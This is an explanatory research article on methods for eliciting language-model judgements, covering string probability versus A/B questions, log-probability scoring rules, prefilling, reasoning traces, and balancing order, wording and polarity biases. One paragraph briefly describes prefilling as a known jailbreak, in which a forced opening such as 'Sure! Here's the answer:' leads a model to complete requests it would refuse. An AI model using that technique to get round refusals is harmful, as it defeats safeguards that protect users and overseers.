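The methods can agree on most pairs even when κ is this low. If each method were right on 90% of pairs, they would agree on 82% of pairs even with unrelated errors, and a κ of 0.25 would correspond to agreement on 86.5%. The low value means that the methods mostly make their mistakes on different pairs, as we would expect if they drew on partly different information.

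Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's answers reflect special access to its own probabilities. If they do, model A's answers should predict A's string probabilities better than those of a very similar model B. The most similar models they compared were versions of OLMo that differed only in the random seed, which changed the order of the training data. After accounting for the similarity between models, the researchers found that a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than another model's. A second experiment, on predicting the last word of a text, gave the same result. They conclude that the knowledge a model shows in its answers is real but distinct from the knowledge it uses to generate sentences.

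These results call for caution for two reasons. First, the correlations between answers and string probabilities never exceeded 0.25 in the main analysis of grammar, but that analysis used only the 294 pairs on which models disagreed most. In the OLMo models, the average correlation was about 0.14 on those pairs and 0.36 on the full set. Second, as Pasternak stresses, the absence of a self-advantage is a null result. The OLMo variants have such similar probabilities that even real self-access would produce only a small difference to detect.

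The two kinds of knowledge may be distinct and both still count. Hu and Levy suggest treating string probability as the model's competence and its answers to prompts as performance, which may fall short of that competence. On that view, a high score on a question might reflect memorised facts about English more than a command of the language. Pasternak proposes a more equal division, in which a model may use different knowledge to interpret the text it receives and to produce a reply. String probability would then be closer to a test of production, and prompting closer to a test of comprehension.

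The evidence so far doesn't decide between these views. Pasternak's account explains why asking a question can work better than comparing string probabilities on text that a model would rarely write. The view that answers are only a degraded report of string probabilities doesn't easily explain this. But Pasternak's account doesn't explain why the two methods make different errors on ordinary sentences, beyond saying that they may use different knowledge. Under either view, if an intervention changes one measure, researchers can't conclude that it changes the other without measuring both.

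### Which format to use

The choice of format depends first on the kind of claim being tested, because some claims rule out some formats. A claim about what the model is likely to write requires string probability. A claim that the model judges one item better than another can use string probability or an A/B question. Neither can support a claim that the model finds a particular item acceptable, so the experimenter has to ask a yes/no question, keep the log-odds and accept that the threshold is part of the result. A failed question is not enough to show that the model lacks some knowledge, especially when the model is small.

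For a comparison, the choice depends on the model's size and on the text. Parameter count is only a rough guide. The reversal came at 70 billion parameters in the models that Song and colleagues tested, while Pasternak found a clear advantage for one A/B wording in a Gemma 4 model with 12 billion. It is safer to check whether the model does well on the A/B question with easy pairs whose answers nobody disputes, presented in both orders.

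| | Text the model might write itself | Text it would rarely write |
|---|---|---|
| Model does badly on the easy A/B pairs | String probability | String probability, with a failure treated as inconclusive |
| Model does well on the easy A/B pairs | Either format, preferably both | A/B question |

Pasternak suggests also testing nonsense sentences, non-standard dialects, socially unacceptable language and plainly false statements, since models may be as disinclined to write these as they are to write strange symbols. Moral dilemmas and false quiz answers often contain text of the last two kinds, so a low string probability may reflect training against writing such things as much as a judgement about them. Pasternak tested only sentence stress, so it is still a prediction that A/B questions would work better on such material.

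## Scoring the options with log-probabilities

After choosing a format, the experimenter has to turn token probabilities into one score for each option. The basic score is the sum of the log-probabilities of the option's tokens. Experimenters can adjust this sum in several ways, and different adjustments can give different options the highest score for the same model output.

### From a continuation to a score

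The first step is to write out each continuation exactly, including capitals, punctuation and any leading space. The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, usually treats "A" and " A" as different tokens. The space before an answer letter can belong to the end of the prompt or to the start of the answer, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two strategies using prompts that differ only in their last line. Either way, every option should follow the same convention, and the prompt should end at a token boundary.

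Next, the experimenter runs the model on the prompt followed by the continuation and reads the log-probability of each token in the continuation. This is called teacher forcing because the experimenter supplies every token. *JET* (2026) leaves out the settings that alter probabilities during text generation, such as temperature (which sharpens or flattens the distribution) and filters that discard unlikely tokens.

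Scoring only the first token of a longer answer is risky. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), the tokeniser splits the label SUPPORTS into "S", "UPPORT" and "S", and REFUTES into "REF" and "UTES". Many other words start with "S", so the probability of that token is a poor measure of how likely the label is. In rare cases, one label had the more likely first token but the other was more likely as a whole.

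The last step is to combine the token values. Three rules are common:

- The sum is the log-probability of the whole option, log P(y | x), where x is the prompt with the item and y is the option.
- The mean is that sum divided by the number of tokens.
- The prior correction is log P(y | x) − log P(y | x₀), where x₀ is a neutral prompt without the item.

The rules can disagree about the same two options:

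| | Option X | Option Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 2 | 4 | |
| Log-probability without the item | −7 | −14 | |
| Sum (log-probability with the item) | −6 | −8 | X |
| Mean per token | −3 | −2 | Y |
| Prior correction | 1 | 6 | Y |

After this prompt, the model is about 7 times as likely to write X as Y. But adding the item multiplies Y's probability by about 400 and X's by only 2.7. The summed log-probability therefore suits claims about what the model will write, and the corrected score suits claims about which option the item supports.

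The mean and the correction favour the same option here, but they can differ. If Y were a stock phrase with a log-probability of −8.5 without the item, its mean would still be −2 and it would win on that measure. Its corrected score would be only 0.5, so X would win after the correction.

The mean is harder to interpret than the other two. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, suggest that it roughly corrects for how probable each string is to begin with. Tokenisers tend to produce vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally frequent, so a string with more tokens is usually rarer. A score called SLOR takes the string's log-probability, subtracts the log-probability expected from the frequencies of its individual tokens alone, and divides the result by length. Popa and colleagues use SLOR for their Romanian sentence pairs, citing earlier work in which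 it predicted people's acceptability ratings better than the other whole-sentence scores tested.

### Surface form competition

Holtzman and colleagues developed the prior correction to deal with a problem with the sum. In one of their examples, the question is what a human should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't among the options. The probabilities of all strings add up to 1, so the probability on "Bathtub" is not available for "Whirlpool bath", and a common word like "Puddle" could score highest. They call this surface form competition, because different wordings of the same idea compete for probability.

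The same thing happens with a rare name for a common thing. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", GPT-3 gave "Canada" the higher probability.

Their correction is called domain-conditional pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log [P(y | x) / P(y | x₀)]

The neutral prompt x₀ is usually the end of the full prompt. If the full prompt is "The bar closed because" and the options are "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM", x₀ is "because". Holtzman and colleagues chose a prompt from the same domain because the models' estimates of an answer's probability varied wildly without any context.

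They tested the rules on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, using 16 test sets. Depending on the model, the correction had the best accuracy, or tied for it, on between 62.5% and about 87% of the sets. Results for the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, show how much depends on the test:

| Test | Sum | Mean | Prior correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
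| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

To check that competition was the cause, the researchers reversed the COPA items. They scored "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so", rather than scoring the two reasons after "The bar closed because". Because the scored string was the same in both cases, competition could not affect the comparison, and all three rules gave identical answers. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the log-probability of the scored string from about −16 to about −20 in the original version but left it at about −12 in the reversed one.

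An experimenter can use the same trick when testing judgements, by comparing how likely the word "acceptable" is after two different items. The word is the same both times, so its length and rarity don't affect the comparison. The choice of rule matters again if the experimenter compares "acceptable" with "morally questionable" after one item, because the two strings differ in length and may differ in rarity.

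The correction did badly on HellaSwag and ARC Easy because it removes all information about an option that doesn't depend on the item, and some of that information helped identify the right answer. In HellaSwag, a language model wrote the wrong endings, and many are strange even without the context. In ARC Easy, many right answers are stock phrases, such as a textbook account of how clouds form. The correction is likely to remove useful information from moral statements too, if the experimenter wants to measure the model's judgement of the statement itself rather than how well it fits a scenario.

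In a steering experiment, the experimenter also has to decide whether to steer the model when measuring the prior on the neutral prompt. A vector that makes the model write more about the sea will raise the probability of "boat" after any prompt. Measuring the prior again under steering removes that general rise. If the experimenter measures the prior only once, without steering, they subtract the same number from the scores before and after steering, so the subtraction doesn't affect the measured change.

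### Pooling and the probability that the options hold

A one-word answer avoids the length problem, but it still has several surface forms. A model can begin its reply with "Yes", " yes" or "YES", and these are usually separate tokens. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) pools them with the formula

s(a) = log Σ exp(o_v)

where o_v is the logit of token v and the sum runs over all accepted forms of answer a. The accepted forms are the uppercase and lowercase spellings, either bare or after a space or a newline, provided that each is a single token. This is the same as adding the probabilities of the forms and then taking the logarithm, apart from a constant that cancels when the experimenter compares two answers.

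Pooling the probabilities of each answer's different forms can change which answer wins. Suppose that "Yes" has a probability of 0.30, " Yes" 0.15 and "yes" 0.05, while "No" has 0.40, " No" 0.02 and "no" 0.01. "No" wins if only "Yes" and "No" are compared, but "Yes" wins after pooling, by 0.50 to 0.43. With names, the forms can be less obvious. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) add up the probabilities of tokens such as "Don", "donald" and "Tru" to predict votes in the 2016 US election.

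The experimenter should also report the total probability of the options, because the log-odds don't show it. If P(yes) = 0.03 and P(no) = 0.01, 96% of the probability is on other tokens, perhaps "I", "Sure" or the first word of a refusal. The log-odds are still ln 3, or about 1.1, which looks like a moderate preference for "yes".

Comparing the options can still be informative when their total probability is low. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, measured how often the most probable first token was one of the answer letters. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, it was a letter in 2.4% of cases, but when they compared the letters alone, the model chose the right one 97.1% of the time. Gemma-2-9B scored 31.8% on the same test, and this rose to 98.3% when the researchers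 supplied the start of its reply, so comparing the letters alone had missed most of what the model knew. The total probability can't distinguish these two cases, but researchers can check the method on easy items with known answers, which the log-odds should get right.

### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Cappelletti and colleagues describe two ways a first-token score can go wrong. The model may start with a token that isn't one of the options, as in "I believe the answer is A". Or the first token may match an option but have another function, as in "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article but is scored as option A.

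Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the highest-scoring letter differed from the answer the model went on to write. They used six instruction-tuned models and asked each question with the options in ten different orders. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the results were:

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy from written answer | Accuracy from first token |
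|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Two scoring methods can have similar accuracy but differ on individual questions. Mixtral's two scores are within half a point of each other, although the methods differ on 9% of questions.

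On opinion questions, the mismatch for Llama 2 7B reached 66.2%, partly because the model often refused to answer. Adding an example that ended in "Answer: C" increased the mismatch for most models. With that example, C had the highest first-token score for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

These models are old, and the mismatch was much smaller in those that followed instructions well, so the percentages probably overstate the problem for current models. Researchers can still check for it by having the model write its answers to a sample of items and counting how often they differ from the top-scoring option. Where the two disagree, the written answer is probably the better guide to behaviour. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, found that in such cases written answers changed less than top-scoring options when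 they altered the question's form.

A common remedy is prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply for it. Cappelletti and colleagues began each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and then read the next token. On MMLU, this raised the share of questions on which Llama-3.1-8B's most probable token was an answer letter from 9.5% to 99.3%. Average accuracy across 14 tests rose for all eight models, by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points. Instructing the model in the prompt to answer only with one of the options had less consistent effects and sometimes lowered accuracy.

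Prefilling doesn't always work so well. For Phi-4-14B on MMLU, it raised the share of valid first tokens only from 10.7% to 41.2%. Ahnert and colleagues also found little benefit when they had ten open models predict how particular people had answered political surveys. Starting the reply with "My answer is" gave a small but significant improvement over plain first-token scores on one of four surveys and a slightly worse result on another. In their larger models, this method also gave low agreement between answers when the options were presented differently (κ = 0.32). Agreement was 0.74 when they forced the model to write one of the valid options in a fixed format, and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own text. The prefix may have helped less because their prompts already contained formatting instructions.

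Prefilling also prevents the model from refusing. AI safety researchers first studied it as an attack, in which an opening such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" leads a model to complete a request it would otherwise decline. Wang, Ma and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section. A prefilled score on those questions would show which answer the model favours when it has to give one, but would hide that it normally refuses.

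### What a log-probability means after instruction tuning

*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) treats token probabilities as an approximation to how often each answer would appear if the same prompt were sent many times. On this reading, a probability of 70% on "Yes" means that the model would answer "Yes" about 70% of the time. It does not show that the model is 70% sure or that 70% of people would agree.

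Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, show why such readings can fail. In 200 separate calls, they asked GPT-4o to produce A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B. The instruction determined which answer the model favoured, but the model's probabilities didn't reflect the requested 70/30 split. When asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

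Across the tests, the difference in logits between the two most probable tokens ranged from 3.75 to more than 16. A 70/30 split needs a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Reducing a difference of 14 to 0.85 would take a temperature of about 16.5, but the service allowed a maximum of 2.

Instruction tuning seems to cause much of this sharpening. Jang and colleagues followed the open model OLMo 2 through its training and measured the total variation distance between its answers and the requested distribution, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. The distance was 0.236 for the base model and rose after each of three further training stages, reaching 0.442. When they gradually added the weight change from instruction tuning to a Qwen2.5 base model, the probability of its most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95. More training on text and code without instructions didn't have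 this effect.

The extra sharpness does not necessarily mean the favoured token is better. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to start solutions to maths problems with each of the 20 most probable first tokens. With the base version of Gemma 4 31B, accuracy fell from 70% for the most probable token to 55% for the twentieth. The instruction-tuned version put nearly all its probability on one token, but was about equally accurate with all 20. Since these tokens begin a solution rather than give the answer, the result applies most directly to a preamble like "Sure".

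Log-odds from an instruction-tuned model can show which answer it favours, and probably for which of two items it favours that answer more. Their size is a poor measure of conviction. Comparing log-odds between a base model and its tuned version is especially risky, since tuning can multiply them all by the same factor without changing any judgement.

An alternative is to ask the model for its confidence as a number. Katz argues against this, saying that models report their own uncertainty poorly, whereas probabilities come directly from the distribution. More recent results in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) complicate that argument. Hsiao had models judge the quality of summaries and compared both kinds of score with expert ratings. In the newer GPT models, confidence stated on a scale from 0 to 100 matched the expert ratings better than a probability-based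 score did on the more subjective qualities. The comparison isn't a clean test, because Hsiao's best prompt for stated confidence also warned the model against overconfidence and made it argue both sides first, while the probability-based prompt did neither.

### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a trace, before it answers. Its probability of giving answer y to prompt x then depends on every trace z that it might write, as *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) sets out:

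P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) P(y | x, z)

This differs from the probability of y when the model answers immediately. An experimenter who reads the first token with reasoning switched off may measure a judgement that the model would revise in normal use.

There are too many possible reasoning traces to sum over, so in practice researchers generate some, read the answer probabilities after each and average them. Ahnert and colleagues read the probabilities for the first token after the reasoning ends, and *Counting on Thinking* reads the answer logits at the same point. For an answer with several tokens, *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026) appends the answer to the trace and sums the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.

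One trace is rarely enough to estimate how often the model says "yes", because the trace usually determines the answer that follows. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that a confidence measure based on log-probabilities was 3% to 20% higher in the answer than in the reasoning before it. Suppose seven of ten traces conclude "yes", each followed by P(yes) = 0.99, and three conclude "no", each followed by P(yes) = 0.01. Any single trace makes the model look almost certain. The average of the ten probabilities is 0.696, which gives log-odds of 0.83. Averaging the ten log-odds instead gives 1.84, or a probability of 0.86, which overstates how often the model says "yes".

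The experimenter can also measure how the preference changes as the model reasons. *STEP* (2026) cuts the trace off after each step, adds "Final Answer:" and rescales the probabilities of the candidate answers to add up to 1. These probabilities show what the model would answer if it had to stop there. *PiCSAR* (2025) adds the log-probability of the trace to that of the answer to choose the best of several traces. This total is unsuitable as a measure of judgement because a trace can have thousands of tokens, and their summed log-probabilities would outweigh that of the answer.

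In an intervention study, reusing a reasoning trace from the unaltered model isolates the intervention's effect on the final step. If the model writes new traces while the intervention is active, the measurement also includes the effect on the reasoning.

### Closed models and the cost of sampling

All of this requires the model's probabilities, which anyone can get if the weights are public. With closed models, access varies by company and by release. Hsiao reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return log-probabilities, and that Anthropic's Claude models never have. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

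A particular model may not support a setting that its provider documents. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists documented settings for up to 20 tokens per position at both OpenAI and Google, but does not claim that every model supports them. Access can also depend on the service used to reach the model. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports that in January 2026 log-probabilities for Gemini were available through Google's Vertex AI platform but not through the ordinary Gemini service. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested 710 working connections on OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, and only 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Most of the companies behind those 164 connections returned the top 20 tokens, but xAI returned 8, and Azure and Fireworks AI returned 5.

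Even services that return log-probabilities often return them only for tokens that the model generates. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) notes that some closed services don't score text supplied by the user, which rules out string probability and longer completions. It used yes/no questions with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini instead, and dropped five cases because "yes" or "no" was missing from the returned tokens. The probability of a missing answer still has an upper bound, since it can't exceed that of the last token on the list. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.90 and the twentieth and last token has 0.0001, the log-odds of "Yes" against a missing "No" are at least ln 9,000, or about 9.1. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) assigns all the unlisted probability to a category called "other", so that the total is still 1.

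Without any log-probabilities, the experimenter can send the same prompt many times and count the answers. The temperature has to be 1, with no filtering of unlikely tokens, or the counts will estimate an altered distribution. After N calls, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is roughly 1/√(N p(1 − p)), where p is the true probability of "yes". With 200 calls, the number that Jang and colleagues made in each condition, this gives:

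| True P(yes) | True log-odds | Expected "yes" answers | Standard error of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100 | 0.14 |
| 10% | −2.2 | 20 | 0.24 |
| 1% | −4.6 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | −6.9 | 0.2 | Usually no estimate, as 82% of such samples contain no "yes" |

Sampling works worst on the lopsided answer probabilities that instruction tuning produces. In one of Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o answered survey questions in the role of a described person, and it gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57% of the person-question pairs. If the logits of two answers differ by 14, the less likely one would appear about once in 1.2 million calls.

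Detecting a small effect by sampling takes many calls, even when the answers are balanced. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in P(yes) from 50% to 55% on a single item, at the 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 1,560 calls before the intervention and 1,560 after it. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, that comes to about 3 million tokens for one item. If the model answers without reasoning, the experimenter can use log-probabilities instead, which need only one call before the intervention and one after.

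## Balancing order, wording and labels

A model may be biased towards the letter "A", the last option in the list or the word "no", regardless of the item's content. Repeating the same prompt doesn't remove this response bias, because the bias shifts the score in the same direction every time. The experimenter can instead write versions of the prompt in which the bias shifts the score in opposite directions, then combine the scores so that the bias cancels out.

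### Reversing two options

Suppose an A/B question offers replies X and Y. Let d be the model's preference for X over Y in log-odds, and let b be its pull towards whichever option comes first and has the letter A. The log-odds of choosing X are then:

L₁ = d + b (X first)

L₂ = d − b (Y first)

L₁ and L₂ are the log-odds that the model picks X over Y in the two orders. Half their sum is d, the preference for X, and half their difference is b, the effect of order. If L₁ is 2.5 and L₂ is −0.5, then d = 1 and b = 1.5. The model picks X with a probability of 92% in one order and 38% in the other, so an experimenter who used only one order could report either a strong preference for X or a mild preference for Y. The balanced log-odds of 1 correspond to a 73% probability of picking X. An experimenter who records only the more likely letter in each order counts one win for X and one for Y, and misses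 this preference.

Reversing the options changes letter and position together, so b combines the effects of both. To separate them, the experimenter also needs versions in which the option labelled B comes first. Across the four versions, X has each letter twice and each position twice. The average log-odds of X are still d. Comparing the versions where X is labelled A with those where it is labelled B gives the effect of the letter, and comparing those where X comes first with those where it comes second gives the effect of position.

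The remedy depends on whether the model's preference is for a letter or a position. *ABCD* (2026) proposes replacing the letters with identical dashes and having the model write out the option it chooses. This removes any preference for a letter, but a preference for the first or last option can remain.

### Rotating several options

With more than two options, the experimenter can rotate them so that each one appears once at every letter. If option j appears at letter r, its log-probability is

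log P = uⱼ + aᵣ − log Z

where uⱼ is the support for the option's content, aᵣ is the pull of that letter and position, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is the same for every option in a prompt. Over K rotations of K options, each option's scores add up to K·uⱼ, plus the sum of all the pulls, minus the sum of the log Z terms. Those last two sums are the same for every option, so the differences between options depend only on content.

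Four options need four prompts. A cheaper method uses only one order and its reversal, but Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show why this can fail. Reversal moves an option from A to D or from B to C, so its two scores contain the pulls of both letters in the pair. In this constructed example, one kind of pull cancels and the other doesn't:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
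| Pull that declines from A to D | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| The same, after adding the reversed order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pull towards the outer letters | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, after adding the reversed order | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Real models have both kinds. On four-option tests, the part that survived reversal had on average about half the spread of the original preference.

Rotating the options doesn't balance every order effect, because most options keep the same neighbour. If an option looks better after a weak one, the four rotations of a four-option question won't balance that advantage, but using all 24 possible orders would.

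### How often the order decides the answer

The flip rate is the share of questions on which a model's chosen content changes when the options rotate. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, measured it for four models on 1,140 questions from MMLU and 1,172 school science questions from ARC-Challenge:

| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flip rate | ARC accuracy | ARC flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
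| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 95.8% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 94.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 89.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 77.2% | 30.0% |

None of these is a leading model in 2026, but their pattern fits a larger study. Ok and colleagues tested 41 versions of open models on 12 benchmarks, and the flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95). Flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. Order is therefore likely to matter most on difficult dilemmas, which researchers studying moral judgement often choose.

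The flip rate doesn't show which letters the model favours. For that, Ok and colleagues measure positional skew, which is how unevenly the answers to the flipping questions fall across the letters. If every option appears equally often at every letter, the unevenness of all the answers together equals the flip rate times the skew. A model that flips on 40% of questions with a skew of 0.05 has the same overall unevenness, 0.02, as one that flips on 10% with a skew of 0.2. Both measures can be calculated without an answer key, so they can be used for moral dilemmas.

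Letter bias and the flip rate can also change independently. When Hanna and Feng had Llama-3.1-8B reason before answering MMLU questions, its accuracy depended much less on which letter held the correct answer, but its flip rate hardly changed, at 53.3%. An experimenter who measured only letter bias would have concluded that reasoning had solved the problem.

Remedies differ in the same way. In the tests with at least three options, accuracy varied by an average of 16.7 percentage points depending on which letter held the correct answer. Ok and colleagues compared two corrections:

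- PriDe estimates the model's preference for each letter from 5% of the items and divides it out of the rest. It reduced the variation to 9.6 points but left the flip rate almost unchanged.
- Multiplying each option's probabilities under an order and its reversal reduced the variation to 8.2 points and removed about a third of the flips.

Using both reduced the variation to 5.3 points. But the reversal method made many answers consistently wrong. The share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points, while accuracy rose by only 2.8. An experimenter using a moral dilemma has no answer key to reveal this.

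*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that published studies disagree about which options models favour, although the size of this bias is well established. Corrections like PriDe need the probability of each option, so if a service doesn't provide these probabilities, the experimenter has to reorder the options instead.

Rotation is also a sensible precaution when a model wrote the test. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten language models write multiple-choice questions, and nearly all of them put the correct answer at D too rarely. Gemini models favoured B and C. A model that tends to answer B would score too well on a test written by a Gemini model.

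### Flipping the polarity of a question

A yes/no question has no options to exchange, but the experimenter can replace its main term with the opposite one. If j is the model's approval of an action and t is its overall pull towards "yes", the log-odds of "yes" are:

"Do you approve of it?": j + t

"Do you oppose it?": −j + t

A polarity flip gives an absolute judgement of a single item if the two terms are exact opposites. Half the difference between the two scores is the judgement, j, and half their sum is the threshold, t. Comparing two items also cancels the threshold, but it only ranks them.

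Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, applied this method to 20 moral dilemmas. In each, an action with overall benefits would break a moral rule, such as killing a tyrant to save others. Huang made 1,353,104 calls to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 23 configurations with different reasoning settings. Several models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main analysis uses the other 18.

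Huang counted answers and so worked with probabilities instead of log-odds. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the action when "yes" endorses it, and p₋ the probability that it endorses the action when "no" does. These two probabilities form a flip pair, from which Huang calculates a stance z and a bias b:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The stance and the bias both run from −1 to +1. Suppose that p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.3. The model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" 90% of the time. It answers "no" to "Do you oppose?" 30% of the time, and so "yes" 70% of the time. The first question alone would show clear approval, and the second alone would show clear opposition. The stance is 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.2, a mild endorsement, and the bias is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, a strong pull towards "yes".

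This bias may come from the word itself or from its position, since "Answer yes or no" always puts "no" last. Huang therefore ran each flip pair with both "yes or no" and "no or yes". The average of the two biases is the word component, and half their difference is the position component. With "yes" first, the apparent bias is the sum of the two components.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had an apparent bias of −0.91, answering "no" about 95% of the time, averaged over the approve and oppose questions. The word component was −0.70, and the position component, a pull towards the last option, was −0.21. Based on these components, putting "no" first would nearly halve the bias, to −0.49.

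Some of this may not be bias, because someone who neither approves nor opposes an action can honestly answer "no" to both questions, and the formula would count that as a pull towards "no". Huang's data make this unlikely to explain most of the effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off both gave ratings close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, yet their word components were −0.70 and −0.03.

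### Separating the word from the verdict

In an ordinary yes/no question, "yes" is both a word and the affirmative verdict. To separate the two, Huang had models answer "A" for yes and "B" for no, then reversed the letters. Combining the two letter assignments with two verbs and two printed orders gives eight prompts per dilemma.

The analysis codes each answer as +1 if its letter stands for "yes" and −1 if it stands for "no". The average over all eight prompts is the verdict attachment. The pulls of letter and position cancel in this average because each letter and position stands for "yes" in half of the prompts. A consistent judgement also cancels because it gives opposite answers to "approve" and "oppose". Reversing the sign of the codes for the "oppose" prompts before averaging gives the stance. The same method gives the pull of the letter and the pull of the position.

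| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no: apparent bias | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Yes/no: word component | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Yes/no: position component | −0.21 | about −0.05 |
| Letters: verdict attachment | +0.04 | +0.42 |
| Letters: pull towards one letter (size only) | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Letters: position component | −0.08 | −0.07 |

Both models had reasoning off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost no verdict attachment, so its many "no" answers reflect a preference for the word "no" more than a tendency to reject things. When the answers were letters, it strongly favoured one of them. These figures are less certain than the others because many of its answers were unusable. Only 736 of the 1,728 planned sets of yes/no answers were complete, and the letter results cover only 11 dilemmas.

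GPT-5.6-Luna looks almost unbiased on the yes/no questions. But with letters, it gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time, averaged over questions about approving and opposing the same actions. Results were similar when Huang used "1" and "2" (+0.38) or "+" and "−" (+0.39). If the model also prefers the affirmative verdict in the yes/no questions, a bias of about −0.45 towards the word "no" must be offsetting that preference. The yes/no questions can't confirm this, because each word always gives the same verdict. Alternatively, translating a verdict into a letter might create the preference.

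Verdict attachment also depends on how the experimenter flips the question. Huang repeated the test with two full questions about opposite courses of action, instead of exchanging "approve" for "oppose". GPT-5.6-Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 (with a confidence interval that included zero), and its word component went from −0.03 to −0.29. The +0.42 therefore applies to one model with one pair of verbs, not to the model's agreeableness in general.

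An earlier version of Huang's paper, which covered fewer models, reported verdict attachment near zero in every frontier model. In the larger set, Claude Sonnet 5 (+0.26) and GPT-5.4-mini (+0.22) also showed verdict attachment with reasoning off, so researchers can't assume that a new model is free of it.

An intervention can change a hidden component without changing the apparent bias. When Huang raised GPT-5.6-Luna's reasoning effort from none to low to high, verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 to +0.22, but the apparent bias barely changed (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09). Someone who measured only the flip pair would have concluded that reasoning had no effect.

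### When a small bias is misleading

Huang calculates the bias from probabilities, so a pull barely changes the result on a dilemma where the model already strongly favours one option. This effect, called saturation, can make any model look unbiased on a set of easy dilemmas.

Huang corrects for this with a two-parameter model:

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts log-odds into a probability. θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, estimated from separate numerical ratings so that it doesn't depend on yes/no answers. The parameter m is the size of the pull in units of stance, and s is how gradually the answer changes as the stance changes. A small s means a decisive model. With m and s both at 0.2, the same pull has very different effects:

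| Stance θ | p₊ | p₋ | Bias b | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (undecided) | 73% | 27% | 0.46 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 95% | 73% | 0.22 | 2 |
| 0.8 (firmly in favour) | 99% | 95% | 0.04 | 2 |

The last column is always 2m/s, so an experimenter who has log-probabilities can avoid most of the problem.

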